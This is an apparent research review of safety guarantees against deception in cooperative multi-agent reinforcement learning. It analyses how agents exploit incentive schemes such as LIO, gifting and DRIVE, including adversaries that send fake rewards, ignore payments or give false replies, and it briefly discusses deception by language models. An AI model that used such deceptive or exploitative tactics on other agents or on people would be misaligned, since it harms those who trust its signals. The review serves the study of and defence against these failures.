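# Safety guarantees against deception in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

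## Learning agents, social dilemmas and what a guarantee would have to say

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each from its own reward signal. The agents might be trading programs in one market or self-driving cars from rival makers on one road. Their interests usually overlap only in part, and when each agent learns only to maximise its own reward, the group often gets less than it could have. Researchers have therefore built methods that lead self-interested agents to cooperate. Some let agents give rewards to one another, while others reward an agent for influencing its neighbours or have it anticipate how those neighbours will learn.

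Chelărescu (2021), in *Deception in Social Learning*, asked what happens when an agent uses one of these channels against the other agents. The review covers what Chelărescu calls social learning, meaning algorithms that let one agent reshape another's reward function. Chelărescu credits these algorithms with advantages, including cooperation without a central controller, but notes that they "have no safety guarantees against deception". That is, there is no proof that a deceiver cannot mislead a cooperative agent and leave it worse off.

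The review contains no experiment of its own, and much of its evidence consists of caveats that the inventors of the methods had already published. Yang and colleagues, whose agents learn to reward one another, had noted that an agent might misuse the rewards, and Lupu and Precup, whose agents give gifts, had pointed to the need for some way to identify free-riders. Chelărescu argues that these caveats matter because an agent that accepts rewards from others trusts their judgement, and most of the research had tested such trust only among identical or very similar agents. This gives little indication of how likely deception is in practice, but the claim that guarantees are missing depends on what anyone has proved, not on that likelihood. To judge the claim, one needs to know what the agents maximise and what they stand to lose.

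### What the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, which normally assigns a probability to each action given what the agent has observed. Its *return* is the total reward it collects over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. This discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase its expected return.

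A *Markov game* puts several such agents into one environment. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and all the agents' actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use a version in which each agent sees only part of the state. In their grid worlds, the view extends 15 squares ahead and 10 from side to side.

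An agent's expected return depends on the other agents' policies as well as its own, so no policy is best regardless of what the others do, and the others' policies keep changing because they learn too. In the experiments of Leibo and colleagues, each agent treats the other as part of the environment. It notices a change in the other's behaviour only through the results of its own actions and does not reason about the cause, so it has no way to suspect deception. Each agent also sees only part of the environment and must act on guesses about the rest, which other agents can deceive it by influencing.

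### The payoffs of a social dilemma

A social dilemma is a game in which mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, yet each agent has a reason to defect. With two agents and two actions, four payoffs describe it:

- R, the reward for mutual cooperation
- S, the "sucker" payoff to an agent that cooperates while the other defects
- T, the temptation payoff to an agent that defects against a cooperator
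- P, the punishment for mutual defection

Leibo and colleagues require R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S. The last condition makes steady cooperation better than taking turns exploiting each other. Agents must also have a reason to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S), and the Prisoner's Dilemma has both. *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) scales the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs to run from 0 to 1, with R = 3/4, S = 0, T = 1 and P = 1/4. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the agent on the left.

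| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3/4, 3/4 | 0, 1 |
| Agent defects | 1, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

Defecting yields 1/4 more than cooperating whatever the other agent does. It yields 1 instead of 3/4 if the other cooperates, and 1/4 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both agents therefore defect, each gets 1/4, a third of what each would get if both cooperated. This is also the game's minimax value, the highest expected payoff an agent can guarantee itself whatever the other does. When the game is repeated, an agent that always cooperates with a constant defector loses 1/4 per round compared with defecting. With a discount factor of 0.99, the default in the experiments of Leibo and colleagues, the total discounted loss over infinitely many rounds is 25.

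In richer games no single action counts as cooperating, so Leibo and colleagues apply the label to whole policies. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam to temporarily remove each other. The researchers trained peaceful policies where apples were plentiful and aggressive ones where apples were scarce, then matched them against each other. The returns gave the payoffs R, S, T and P, which formed a Prisoner's Dilemma. Sorting policies this way requires a threshold, and some policies may count as neither cooperative nor defecting. This complicates any proof that an agent will not lose by cooperating, because the proof must define which policy would have counted as refusing to cooperate.

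*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) extends the definition to larger groups. For each number of cooperators already present, it compares what one more cooperator would earn with what one more defector would earn. The paper applies this extended definition to two games that recur in the literature.

In *Harvest*, agents collect apples worth 1 each. Apples are more likely to regrow when more of them remain nearby, with a chance of 0.005 for one apple nearby and 0.05 for three or more. A patch never recovers once the agents pick it bare, so although each agent gains by picking fast, they all lose if everyone does.

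In *Cleanup*, apples grow only while the agents keep down the waste in a separate aquifer, and an agent can't collect apples while it is cleaning. Every episode starts with too much waste for any apple to grow, so at least one agent has to clean, but each agent does best if others do the cleaning.

### Deception, manipulation and exploitation

An agent can come to grief in these games in several ways, and a proof against one of them may leave the others untouched.

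*Deception* means causing another agent to hold a false belief, in a way that serves the deceiver. Suppose the agents in Cleanup could send messages. One stands by the aquifer and reports that the waste is about to stop the apples growing, although the water is clear. A second agent, which cannot see the aquifer from the field, believes the report and sensibly sets off to clean. The first then eats the apples the second left behind.

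*Manipulation* means steering another agent's choices or learning for one's own benefit, with or without a false belief. In Chelărescu's example from Harvest, an agent with an unlimited supply of rewards gives the others gifts for staying put. They learn to explore too little, and the giver keeps most of the apples. Chelărescu calls this deception, but the gifts are real, and the recipients may be wrong only about where the habit of staying put leads. They lose heavily in apples, though they may still come out ahead if the gifts count toward their total reward.

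*Exploitation* occurs when an agent earns less by cooperating than it would have earned by refusing, even if it holds no false belief. For example, an agent that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma is exploited by an opponent that truthfully announces it will defect. The cooperator earns 0, but would have earned 1/4 by refusing.

Hughes and colleagues found a less artificial case. They made agents averse to inequality by subtracting from each agent's reward a penalty proportional to how far it was ahead of the others (a crude model of guilt) or behind them (envy). Every agent could observe a smoothed record of everyone's rewards, so no agent could hide how well it was doing. Groups of five guilty agents solved Cleanup, with two of them consistently doing the cleaning. Yet Hughes and colleagues describe these agents as "quite exploitable", because guilt produced cooperation only when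 the population shared it. They inferred this weakness without training an agent to exploit the guilty ones, so they did not measure how much such an agent could take.

Deception can leave its target better off. In the Stag Hunt, a dilemma with fear but no greed, Roman and colleagues set R = 1, S = 0, T = 3/4 and P = 1/4. Suppose one agent falsely claims that it has already committed to cooperating, and the other believes this and cooperates. The liar's best reply is then to cooperate too, and both earn 1 instead of the 1/4 they would have earned if mutual suspicion had led both to defect. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) reports a growing recognition, especially in social robotics, that deception often benefits the deceived as well as the deceiver.

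### Payoffs or beliefs

Chelărescu borrows two older definitions of deception. Bond and Robinson (1988) define it as a "false communication that tends to benefit the communicator", and Whaley (1982), a military strategist, as a "distortion of perceived reality". Wagner and Arkin (2009) adopted Bond and Robinson's definition for their work on robots because it covers unconscious and unintentional deception, such as that found in biology. Researchers who use it therefore don't have to decide whether a trained policy intends anything.

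Both definitions involve some kind of falsehood, but Bond and Robinson's also depends on payoff, while Whaley's depends only on belief. One would therefore want to prove different things under each definition.

A guarantee based on payoffs limits how much a deceiver can gain from a false signal or how much the recipient can lose from it. The game already defines rewards as numbers, so one can state such a limit without looking inside the agent. A lie can satisfy one limit and violate the other. The Stag Hunt lie, for example, stays within a limit on the recipient's loss but breaks a rule that lying must never profit the liar. Both kinds of guarantee allow false beliefs as long as the relevant payoff stays within bounds.

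A guarantee built on beliefs would limit how far an agent's beliefs could be from the truth, or would keep doubtful beliefs from affecting its actions. Either approach requires a belief that can be measured. A neural network policy maps observations to actions, and it may contain nothing that corresponds to a belief such as "the water is clear". Accurate beliefs also wouldn't protect the guilty agents from exploitation, since they could already see how much each agent was earning and were still exploitable.

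Whaley's definition is broader in one respect. He held that one distorts reality either by showing the false or by hiding the true, and hiding involves no false communication. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, distinguishes fabrication, omission, and technically true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. A rule that every message must be true would stop only the fabrications. Researchers disagree about whether silence should count as deception. Searcy and Nowicki exclude the withholding of a signal in their account of animal signals, which *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) follows closely, whereas the survey *AI Deception* (2025) includes strategic silence.

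That survey also combines the two tests. It counts a signal as deceptive when the receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the signaller's own, acts rationally on that belief, and thereby brings the signaller an actual or potential benefit. The definition requires neither intention on the signaller's part nor loss to the receiver, so an agent could meet it without harming its target.

### The four parts of a guarantee

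A guarantee is a proved bound on what can go wrong, for a stated class of opponents and under stated assumptions. To read one, it helps to separate the quantity it bounds, the threat model, the assumptions, and the certainty with which the bound holds. Roman and colleagues use a compact example from game theory. A strategy σ is epsilon-safe if its expected payoff u never falls more than ε below the minimax value v, whatever the opponent does:

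E[u(σ, τ)] ≥ v − ε, for every opponent strategy τ.

This condition limits how far the agent's own payoff can fall below its minimax value v. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, always defecting meets the condition with ε = 0, but always cooperating meets it only with ε = 1/4, because the agent may lose its entire minimax value. An agent that a deceiver holds down to 1/4 still counts as safe by this measure, even though it would have earned 3/4 with an honest partner. Other guarantees bound the deceiver's gain or an agent's regret, which is how much more the agent would have earned, in hindsight, under a specified alternative way of playing.

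The threat model defines what a deceiver knows and can do. Epsilon-safety allows τ to be the strategy that hurts the agent most, but it covers only how the opponent plays. Chelărescu cites an experiment by Lin and colleagues on the video game StarCraft II, in which an attacker manipulated the observations of one member of a cooperative team, and the team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%. A bound over opponent strategies does not cover such an attack unless tampering is one of the opponent's moves in the game. The same is true of gifts, which change the payoffs.

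Checking the bound also assumes that the payoffs are known, since they are needed to compute v, but in a game such as Harvest they usually have to be estimated. Methods that make agents care about fairness typically make a less obvious assumption, that all agents face the same incentives. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prisoners in the usual dilemma, one of whom has a prior conviction that adds five years to any sentence. When this prisoner defects against a cooperating partner, the defector gets five years and the partner three, so an agent that compares raw payoffs will mistake the exploiter for the victim. Demir and colleagues saw something similar when they trained agents on a version of Harvest in which an apple was worth 0.5 to half of the agents and 1.5 to the rest. Under one standard fairness method, the low-reward agents learned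 to aim their beams at the high-reward ones, which narrowed the gap in rewards.

Finally, the certainty of a guarantee depends on how often its bound may fail. Epsilon-safety applies to an expected value, so a single episode can end well below the bound. Other results hold with a stated probability or in every run. A guarantee about the average may be enough for a program that makes thousands of small trades, but it is not enough for a car at a junction.

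### Why scores among copies are not enough

Most of the evidence for cooperative methods comes instead from training several agents with the same algorithm, letting them play together, and reporting their average return. Very simple policies show what this score can miss. Tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's previous move. Over 100 undiscounted rounds with the payoffs above, it compares with two cruder policies as follows.

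| Policy | Total against a copy of itself | Total against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 75 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 75 | 24.75 |
| Always defect | 25 | 25 |

The first two policies are indistinguishable when they play copies of themselves. Against a defector, one earns nothing, while the other loses 1/4 once before it adapts. The third policy is the only one that never falls below the minimax value, yet it ranks last in the test with copies.

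A copy of the agent is only one of the opponents that a threat model may include, and it is unusually accommodating because it has the same habits of trust that the agent learned in training. Chelărescu cites work by Hu and colleagues on agents that learn by playing against themselves. Such agents can reach the best possible joint score through idiosyncratic conventions and then do badly with new partners, even when those partners have the same goal. Testing with more varied partners would catch some of these failures, but a deceiver could still behave in ways the testers left out.

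Pooling rewards also hides how they are divided among the agents. A group can score well on collective return, a common headline figure, while one member does the cleaning and the others eat. Hughes and colleagues hold that no single number can adequately track a group with mixed incentives, so they also report equality and sustainability. An equality score can reveal a lopsided division in the runs that produced it, but it doesn't limit how lopsided the division can become with a different partner.

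## Agents that reward one another: how the methods work and how they are exploited

An agent that wants the aquifer cleaned can reward a neighbour for cleaning it. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) built agents that learn which of their neighbours' actions to reward, and by how much. Both sets of exploitation experiments described below target their method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO).

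### How an LIO agent learns what to pay

Every LIO agent has two parts. Its policy chooses actions as usual, while a separate neural network, the *incentive function*, sets the rewards the agent gives to others. Learning runs in a cycle involving a sender, A, and a recipient, B, although in practice every agent plays both roles.

1. The agents play an episode. At each step, A's incentive function takes in what A observes and what B does, and outputs a payment to B between 0 and a fixed maximum. B's reward is then r_B = r_env + r_η, where r_env comes from the environment, r_η is A's payment, and η stands for the parameters of A's incentive function. With more agents, B adds up the payments from all of them.

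2. B updates its policy parameters θ by an ordinary policy gradient step, θ′ = θ + β Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ) Gₜ. Here β is the step size, π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability of B's action given its observation, and Gₜ is the discounted total of everything B receives from step t onwards, payments included. The gradient term points in the direction that makes action aₜ more likely, so B comes to repeat the actions that high totals followed.

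3. The agents play a second episode with their updated policies. A now adjusts η to increase J_A(θ′) − αL(η), where J_A is A's expected return from the environment, L is the discounted sum of the payments A made in the first episode, and α sets how much that cost counts.

A uses the chain rule to work out how to adjust its payments. It multiplies the effect of its payments on B's update, ∂θ′/∂η, by the effect of B's updated policy on A's own return, ∂J_A/∂θ′. LIO is a form of opponent shaping because A chooses its payments for their effect on how B learns. To do the calculation, A needs B's policy parameters or an estimate of them from B's behaviour.

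A's objective does not include B's return. A rewards B because the reward shifts B's policy in A's favour, and the cost term pushes A to give no more reward than that shift requires.

### The Escape Room

Yang and colleagues illustrate the method with a small game, the Escape Room. In the two-player version, both agents start between a lever and a door, and the door opens only if one of them pulls the lever. An agent receives a reward of -1 for pulling the lever and 10 for leaving through the open door, which ends the episode. An agent that moves to the door while nobody is at the lever also receives -1, and an agent that stays put receives 0. If nobody escapes, the episode ends after five steps.

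The best joint return is 10 − 1 = 9. But if the agents can't reward each other, the agent at the lever gets −1, when it could have had 0 by staying put. If the agent at the door gives it x of its own reward for pulling the lever, the lever agent gets x − 1 and the door agent gets 10 − x. Any x from 1 to 10 therefore leaves both at least as well off as if neither had moved. With x = 2, the maximum in the experiments, the lever agent gets 1 and the door agent gets 8.

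LIO can find such a reward by trial and error. B sometimes pulls the lever while exploring. If A happens to give B more than 1 for this, B's update makes pulling more likely, so A finds the door open more often in the second episode. LIO uses the chain rule to link A's higher return to the reward for pulling, and A then increases that reward. Rewards for B's other actions don't raise A's return, so the cost term shrinks them.

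Over 20 runs, pairs of LIO agents came close to the joint return of 9. Groups of three, which need two agents at the lever, came close to their best return of 8. Plain policy gradient learners, which cannot reward each other, ended with a negative joint return. Yang and colleagues also tried giving these learners an ordinary "give reward" action, which sometimes worked, but the results varied widely between runs. They attribute this to the delay between giving a reward and its effect. The recipient's behaviour changes only after many learning updates, usually several episodes later, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with what follows in the same episode.

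In a two-player version of Cleanup, one LIO agent learned to clean while the other collected almost all the apples and gave rewards to the cleaner. Yang and colleagues scored these runs by environment rewards, so the scores do not show how the rewards given to the cleaner affected each agent's share of the total.

The rewards also became less selective late in training. Yang and colleagues tested an apple-collecting agent with two scripted partners, one that cleaned up waste and one that fired its cleaning beam but missed. Up to 35,000 episodes, the agent gave clearly more reward for real cleaning. After 40,000, it also rewarded misses, probably because its regular partner no longer missed and it had stopped distinguishing misses from cleaning. A partner could have earned these rewards by pretending to clean, although nobody trained one to do so.

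### What the convergence proof covers

Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their payoffs are R = −1, S = −3, T = 0 and P = −2. Let η_C and η_D be what A pays B for cooperating and for defecting. Defecting earns B 1 more from the environment whatever A does, so B's probability of cooperating changes in proportion to

η_C − η_D − 1.

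B's cooperation is again worth 2 to A whatever A does, so A's updates raise η_C and lower η_D at a constant rate. Eventually η_C − η_D exceeds 1, and B then cooperates more and more. The same argument applies with the roles reversed.

The proof uses exact gradients and leaves out the cost of paying. Without that cost, the payment for cooperation can only grow. In the full method, the cost gives A a reason to pay less once B cooperates reliably, and the proof does not cover that phase.

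It also covers only pairs of LIO agents. When Yang and colleagues paired an LIO agent with a plain policy gradient learner, the plain learner cooperated while the LIO agent defected. The environment then gives the cooperator −3 and the defector 0. Whether this counts as exploitation depends on the rewards the LIO agent gives the plain learner. For cooperation to be worthwhile, those rewards must be at least 1 higher for cooperating than for defecting, which brings the plain learner's total to −2 or better. It therefore does at least as well as the −2 it would get from mutual defection while the rewards last, but does worse by 1 per round if they stop and it keeps cooperating.

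Yang and colleagues warned that agents could misuse rewards, but they have no remedy yet. They also note that an agent in LIO cannot reject a reward, and suggest that a more intelligent agent might accept only some rewards, depending on how the sender behaves.

### Gifts, influence, guilt and a central planner

In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) let agents give rewards to one another, alongside actions such as moving and harvesting. Each agent still maximises its own return. They found that gifting can greatly improve learning in a game about harvesting a shared resource. Chelărescu reports in the review that gifting worked best when givers paid out of their own rewards, but that it needed a very large number of opportunities to give. Lupu and Precup warn that free-riders may live off the group's generosity.

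In *zero-sum gifting*, the giver loses what the recipient gains. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) proves that adding it to a one-shot game creates no new pure-strategy Nash equilibria, which are combinations of fixed actions from which no agent would gain by deviating alone. Because all agents act at once, a gift cannot change what the recipient does in that round, so the giver would do better to keep it. Gifting therefore cannot add a harmful equilibrium to such a game, but it also cannot make mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The paper's experiments use coordination games, where a cooperative equilibrium already exists and gifts make learners more likely to reach it. The proof does not cover repeated play, in which a gift can change what the recipient learns.

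In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), each agent divides its reward among the group, including itself. The shares depend on a computed measure of the agent's relationship with each of the others. They add up to 1, which at least prevents an agent from giving away more reward than it has.

Jaques and colleagues reward agents for influencing their neighbours. As Chelărescu describes the method, an agent maximises αe + βc, where e is the environment reward and c measures the agent's causal influence on others. The method calculates c by estimating how a neighbour would have acted if the agent had done something else. In experiments, it raised collective returns in social dilemmas, but Jaques and colleagues noted that it brings a risk of deception. This may be because the formula rewards influence whether or not it helps the neighbour,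 so a false signal can earn as much as a true one that changes the neighbour's behaviour equally. Chelărescu reports no proof that limits this risk.

The inequity aversion method of Hughes and colleagues instead changes how an agent values its own success. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that defects against a cooperator values the outcome at T − g(T − S), where g is the weight on guilt. With the payoffs used earlier (R = 3/4, S = 0, T = 1 and P = 1/4), guilt removes the temptation to defect only if g is greater than 1/4. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) tried the method in a Prisoner's Dilemma with g = 0.05, a value they took from Hughes and colleagues, and their agents failed to cooperate. A larger weight would restrain the agents that have it, but the method puts no limit on what a partner without guilt can take, and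 such a partner would still gain the full temptation payoff. Hughes and colleagues conceded this weakness.

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, gave the power to pay to a separate planner, which watches the players and adds a reward or punishment to each one's payoff. The planner looks one learning step ahead. If θ stands for the players' current parameters and Δθ for their next updates, it chooses payments to maximise V(θ + Δθ), where V is the sum of all players' returns from the game itself. For small updates,

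V(θ + Δθ) ≈ V(θ) + Σᵢ Δθᵢ · ∇ᵢV(θ).

The payments affect this expression only through the updates Δθᵢ, so the planner tries to steer each player's next update towards a higher total. Baumann and colleagues tested the planner on three two-player dilemmas, including Chicken, which has greed but no fear. The table gives the probability of mutual cooperation, averaged over ten training runs of 4,000 episodes each.

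| Game | No planner | With planner | 4,000 episodes after the planner stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Cooperation continued without the planner only in the Stag Hunt, where neither player gains by abandoning it. These results are experimental, and no theorem supports them. They also depend on the planner having good information. When it had to estimate the players' returns from sampled play, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma reached only 61.3%.

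Baumann and colleagues admit that players in adversarial settings may want to conceal their inner workings, which the planner needs to know. The planner can infer them from the players' actions, but a player could choose actions that mislead it. The planner may also exploit the players. Its learning rule works for other goals too, and if V were one player's return instead of the sum of all players' returns, the planner would use the others for that player's benefit. In the review, Chelărescu objects that the method assumes a benevolent planner whose payments the players cannot refuse.

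### Measuring exploitation under LIO

Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis, tried to measure the misuse that Yang and colleagues had warned about. It compares agents that learn independently, without payments, with agents that use LIO. The exploitation of agent i in episode t is

eᵢ(t) = max(0, G_independent − G_LIO),

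where each G is the agent's return and G_LIO includes payments. The comparison is with a world in which nobody pays anybody, which may differ from what the agent would have earned by refusing payments while its partner carried on with LIO.

The measure also depends on how well the independent learners do. In the original Escape Room, they sometimes find the door open while exploring, learn to rush for it, and end up losing 1 each. An LIO agent that pulls the lever without getting a reward from the others also loses 1, so its measured exploitation is zero.

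Chelărescu therefore cut the door's reward from 10 to 1.1. Independent learners then stayed put and earned 0. Two LIO agents learned to open the door, but one took the whole 1.1. The other kept pulling the lever after the first stopped rewarding it, and ended below 0.

The smaller reward also makes it much harder to find a transfer that leaves neither agent worse off. The lever agent must receive at least 1 to break even, and the door agent can give at most 1.1 without losing reward overall. That range is only 0.1 wide, compared with 9 in the original game. The experiment clearly shows LIO settling outside the range, but LIO might do so less often in games with more to share. Chelărescu does not say how many runs the curves summarise, so they don't show how often LIO fails.

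To let recipients protect themselves, Chelărescu added an action that discards an incoming payment at the sender's expense. He hoped senders would learn to offer enough to make up for what recipients lost by cooperating. The agents stopped exploiting each other but also stopped cooperating. Neither learned to make an acceptable offer, and both stayed at the start and earned 0.

Part of the trouble may be that an agent can reject only the rewards it is sent, whereas the lever agent lost out after it stopped receiving them. Rejection also affects the sender's behaviour only after the sender has learned from it. The recipient learns when to reject by ordinary reinforcement learning, so it faces the same delay that made the "give reward" action unreliable. Chelărescu proposes that recipients instead learn to reject by looking ahead, as LIO senders do when they set rewards.

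In Cleanup, one agent cleaned and finished with a return of about +100, while the other collected the apples, transferred reward to the cleaner, and finished with about −60. Independent learners earned about +5 each. The LIO pair therefore earned about 40 together, four times as much as the independent learners, but the agent that collected the apples would have been about 65 better off without LIO. Chelărescu reports that whenever this agent tried to reduce its transfers enough to make a profit, the other stopped cooperating.

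LIO's settings may also explain the overspending. An episode of Cleanup in Yang and colleagues' experiments lasts 50 steps, and an agent can pay its partner at most 2 per step, for a maximum of 100. The cleaner received this amount, and an agent that collected 40 apples and paid out 100 would finish at −60. The cost weight α is only 0.0001 in this game, so a payment of 100 counts as a cost of 0.01 when the agent adjusts its incentive function. Chelărescu kept the default settings, which gave the paying agent almost no reason to limit its payments. An action that rejects incoming payments would not have helped this agent, because its losses came from the payments it made.

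### Fake incentives

The agents in the thesis exploited one another as a by-product of ordinary learning. *PIMbot* (Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead put a deliberately adversarial agent among LIO agents. The experiments ran the Escape Room and the Prisoner's Dilemma in a robot simulator, ten times each.

In one attack, the adversary sends the other agents a reward of 50 whatever they do. LIO limits the size of rewards, but the limit is part of the sender's own network, and recipients accept any amount. In the Escape Room, the agents had some success during the first 1,800 episodes, while they were still exploring, but their success rate then fell sharply.

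According to Nikkhoo and colleagues, the fall occurs because a payment of 50 is so much larger than any other reward that the recipient's total is about 50 whatever it does. The gradient is therefore zero, and the recipient's policy stops changing.

This explanation confuses the size of the return with its slope. Suppose that every episode has the same length. Adding a constant C to each reward raises Gₜ by an amount Kₜ that depends only on how many steps remain. On average, this changes the policy gradient at step t by

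Σₐ π(a | oₜ) ∇ log π(a | oₜ) Kₜ = Kₜ ∇ Σₐ π(a | oₜ) = Kₜ ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1. The expected gradient is the same with the constant as without it, so an agent that had a reason to pull the lever still has it.

The constant does make the gradient noisier. For example, an agent might choose with equal probability between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0, using a policy with a single parameter (the log-odds of the first action). Its sampled gradient is 0.5 after the first action and 0 after the second, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.25. Adding 50 to both rewards changes the samples to 25.5 and −25. The mean is still 0.25, but the standard deviation rises to 25.25. The agent would then need about 10,000 samples to estimate the mean as precisely as it previously did with one.

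Subtracting the average return removes most of this noise. Altmann and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every reward does not change the policy gradient if agents rescale their returns to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The proof assumes that the constant adds the same amount to the return at every step, which is only approximately true towards the end of an episode.

However, the fall may have a different explanation, because Escape Room episodes vary in length. Under the rules of Yang and colleagues, an episode ends when an agent escapes, or after five steps if none does. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 50 per step is worth about 245 over five steps. An agent that escapes at the first step gets only 60, which is 10 for escaping plus one reward of 50. Staying in the room is therefore worth about 185 more, so an agent that learns well will avoid escaping.

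The fall in success fits this second explanation better, because if the recipients' policies had stopped changing early on, the agents should have kept escaping about as often as they did when acting almost at random. Nikkhoo and colleagues do not report a control that would show which explanation is right, such as the same attack with fixed-length episodes.

The right defence depends on which explanation is correct. Rescaling returns reduces noise, but an agent that gets more reward by prolonging the episode will still prolong it. Enforcing LIO's usual limit of 2 per step would only partly help. An agent at an open door would still leave, because leaving would give it 12. But the agent at the lever would still have reason to stay put, because five rewards of 2 are worth 9.8 to it and opening the door at once would give it only 1.

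This attack ruins the task without any obvious benefit to the adversary. Chelărescu's measure would also fail to detect it, because it counts the rewards agents send one another at full value, so the recipients appear to do extremely well. They have lost something only if these rewards are worth nothing outside the learning update. Nikkhoo and colleagues call the rewards fake, and the adversary sends a fixed number without considering any loss to itself.

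### Why the failures recur

In these experiments, no agent checks the sender of an incentive. An LIO recipient adds the incentive to its reward as if it came from the environment, regardless of whether the sender has that much reward to give or what the sender stands to gain. A size limit would catch an incentive of 50, but not a small incentive for doing nothing or a promising series of incentives that is about to end. To catch those, the recipient would have to predict what the incentives will lead to.

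The methods also rely on all agents learning in the same way. In another of their attacks, Nikkhoo and colleagues had one agent ignore the payments it received but keep sending its own. It consistently earned more than the others, probably because nobody could pay it to take the costly role. In the two-player Escape Room, the agents reached the best joint return sooner, after 12,500 episodes instead of 20,000, so the change would look like an improvement in a test of group performance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same behaviour gave the adversary its highest payoff at the other agent's expense. Ignoring payments is profitable as long as the others still respond to them, but when both agents in the thesis could reject payments, neither escaped.

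Some attacks do not require agents to reward one another. Nikkhoo and colleagues also tested an agent that stayed where it started. The success rate fell to zero in games that needed every agent, but when a group of four needed only two agents at the lever, the other three still completed the task, with two pulling the lever and the third leaving through the door.

Finally, a sender can stop rewarding the recipient after the recipient's policy has settled. The recipient then has a reason to change back, but it may do so slowly, and until it does, the sender benefits from its cooperation without rewarding it. Suppose the recipient pulls the lever with probability p and otherwise stays put, and that pulling now reduces its reward by 1. For the one-parameter policy above, the expected gradient is −p(1 − p). This is −0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about −0.01 at p = 0.99, so an agent that is almost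 certain to cooperate starts to unlearn cooperation about 25 times more slowly than an undecided one.

Agents may not keep cooperating once the rewards for it stop. In the experiments of Baumann and colleagues, players in the Prisoner's Dilemma had almost entirely returned to defection 4,000 episodes after the planner stopped rewarding them. More exploration would speed up this change, and Nikkhoo and colleagues suggest that agents keep exploring independently of any cooperation scheme. However, Yang and colleagues note that high exploration can make agents stray from cooperation.

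### Incentive methods of 2025 and 2026

Refusing all payments would avoid most of these problems, but at a large loss to the group. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of benchmark games, measures the smallest amount of reward exchange that brings a group to at least 95% of the best return found. Every game needed some exchange, and the lowest exchange ratio was 0.25, in Coop Mining.

Newer methods therefore try to adapt incentives to the situation. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) use punishment, which lowers the punisher's reward as well as the defector's. Their agents learn to judge how serious a defection is and vary their probability of punishing, so that they lose less reward on ineffective punishments. The agents outperformed earlier methods in several social dilemmas, but such results do not guarantee a limit on the harm that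 a dishonest punisher could do.

Altmann and colleagues offer a proof for their method, Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange (DRIVE). When an agent does at least as well as expected, it reports its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the difference Δ between its own recent average reward and the reported figure. The first agent adds Δ to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts Δ from its own. With several neighbours, each agent uses the lowest difference.

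In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that repeatedly defects against a cooperator reports 1. The cooperator has an average of 0 and replies with Δ = −1, so the defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 1. Two agents that make the same choice have equal rewards, and nothing changes. The first agent's payoffs are now:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3/4 | 1 |
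| Agent defects | 0 | 1/4 |

Cooperating is better whatever the other agent does. Altmann and colleagues prove that this holds in every two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, and that it still holds after multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number or adding the same constant to them. Schemes with fixed payments lack this second property. For example, in MATE, an earlier method from several of the same researchers, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, which must be at least P − S and at least (T − R)/3. A token of 1/4 is enough with the payoffs used here, but not if they double. LIO agents learn what payments to make, but they also cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma when Altmann and colleagues changed the scale of the payoffs.

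The theorem assumes that both agents follow the protocol truthfully. Altmann and colleagues also work out that if one agent defects and never reports its reward, it keeps the full payoff of 1 and the cooperator gets 0. They argue that such a defector also loses the benefits of the exchange, but with two agents there are no such benefits, since two cooperators would answer each other with Δ = 0. Silent defection thus earns 1/4 more than cooperation, as in the original dilemma, and leaves the honest cooperator 1/4 below its minimax value.

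False replies can also punish an honest agent. Suppose two agents cooperate and each earn 3/4. One reports this truthfully, and the other pretends that its average is 0, so it replies with Δ = −3/4. The rule then cuts the honest agent's reward to 0 and raises the liar's to 3/2. The honest agent would learn from these rewards that cooperation earns it nothing.

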